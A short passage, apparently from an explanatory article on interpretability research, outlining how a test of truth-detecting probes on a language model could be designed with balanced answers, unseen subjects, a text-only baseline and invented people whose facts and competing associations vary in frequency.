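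The test would need equal numbers of true and false answers for each relation, or a probe could succeed by learning, for example, that answers about birthplaces are usually wrong. It would also need subjects absent from the probe's training data, and an encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used, to check that correctness can't be predicted from the text of the question and answer alone. With invented people, researchers could teach a model both the true fact and the competing association, vary how often each appears, and see whether the probe still favours the fact when the association appears more often.
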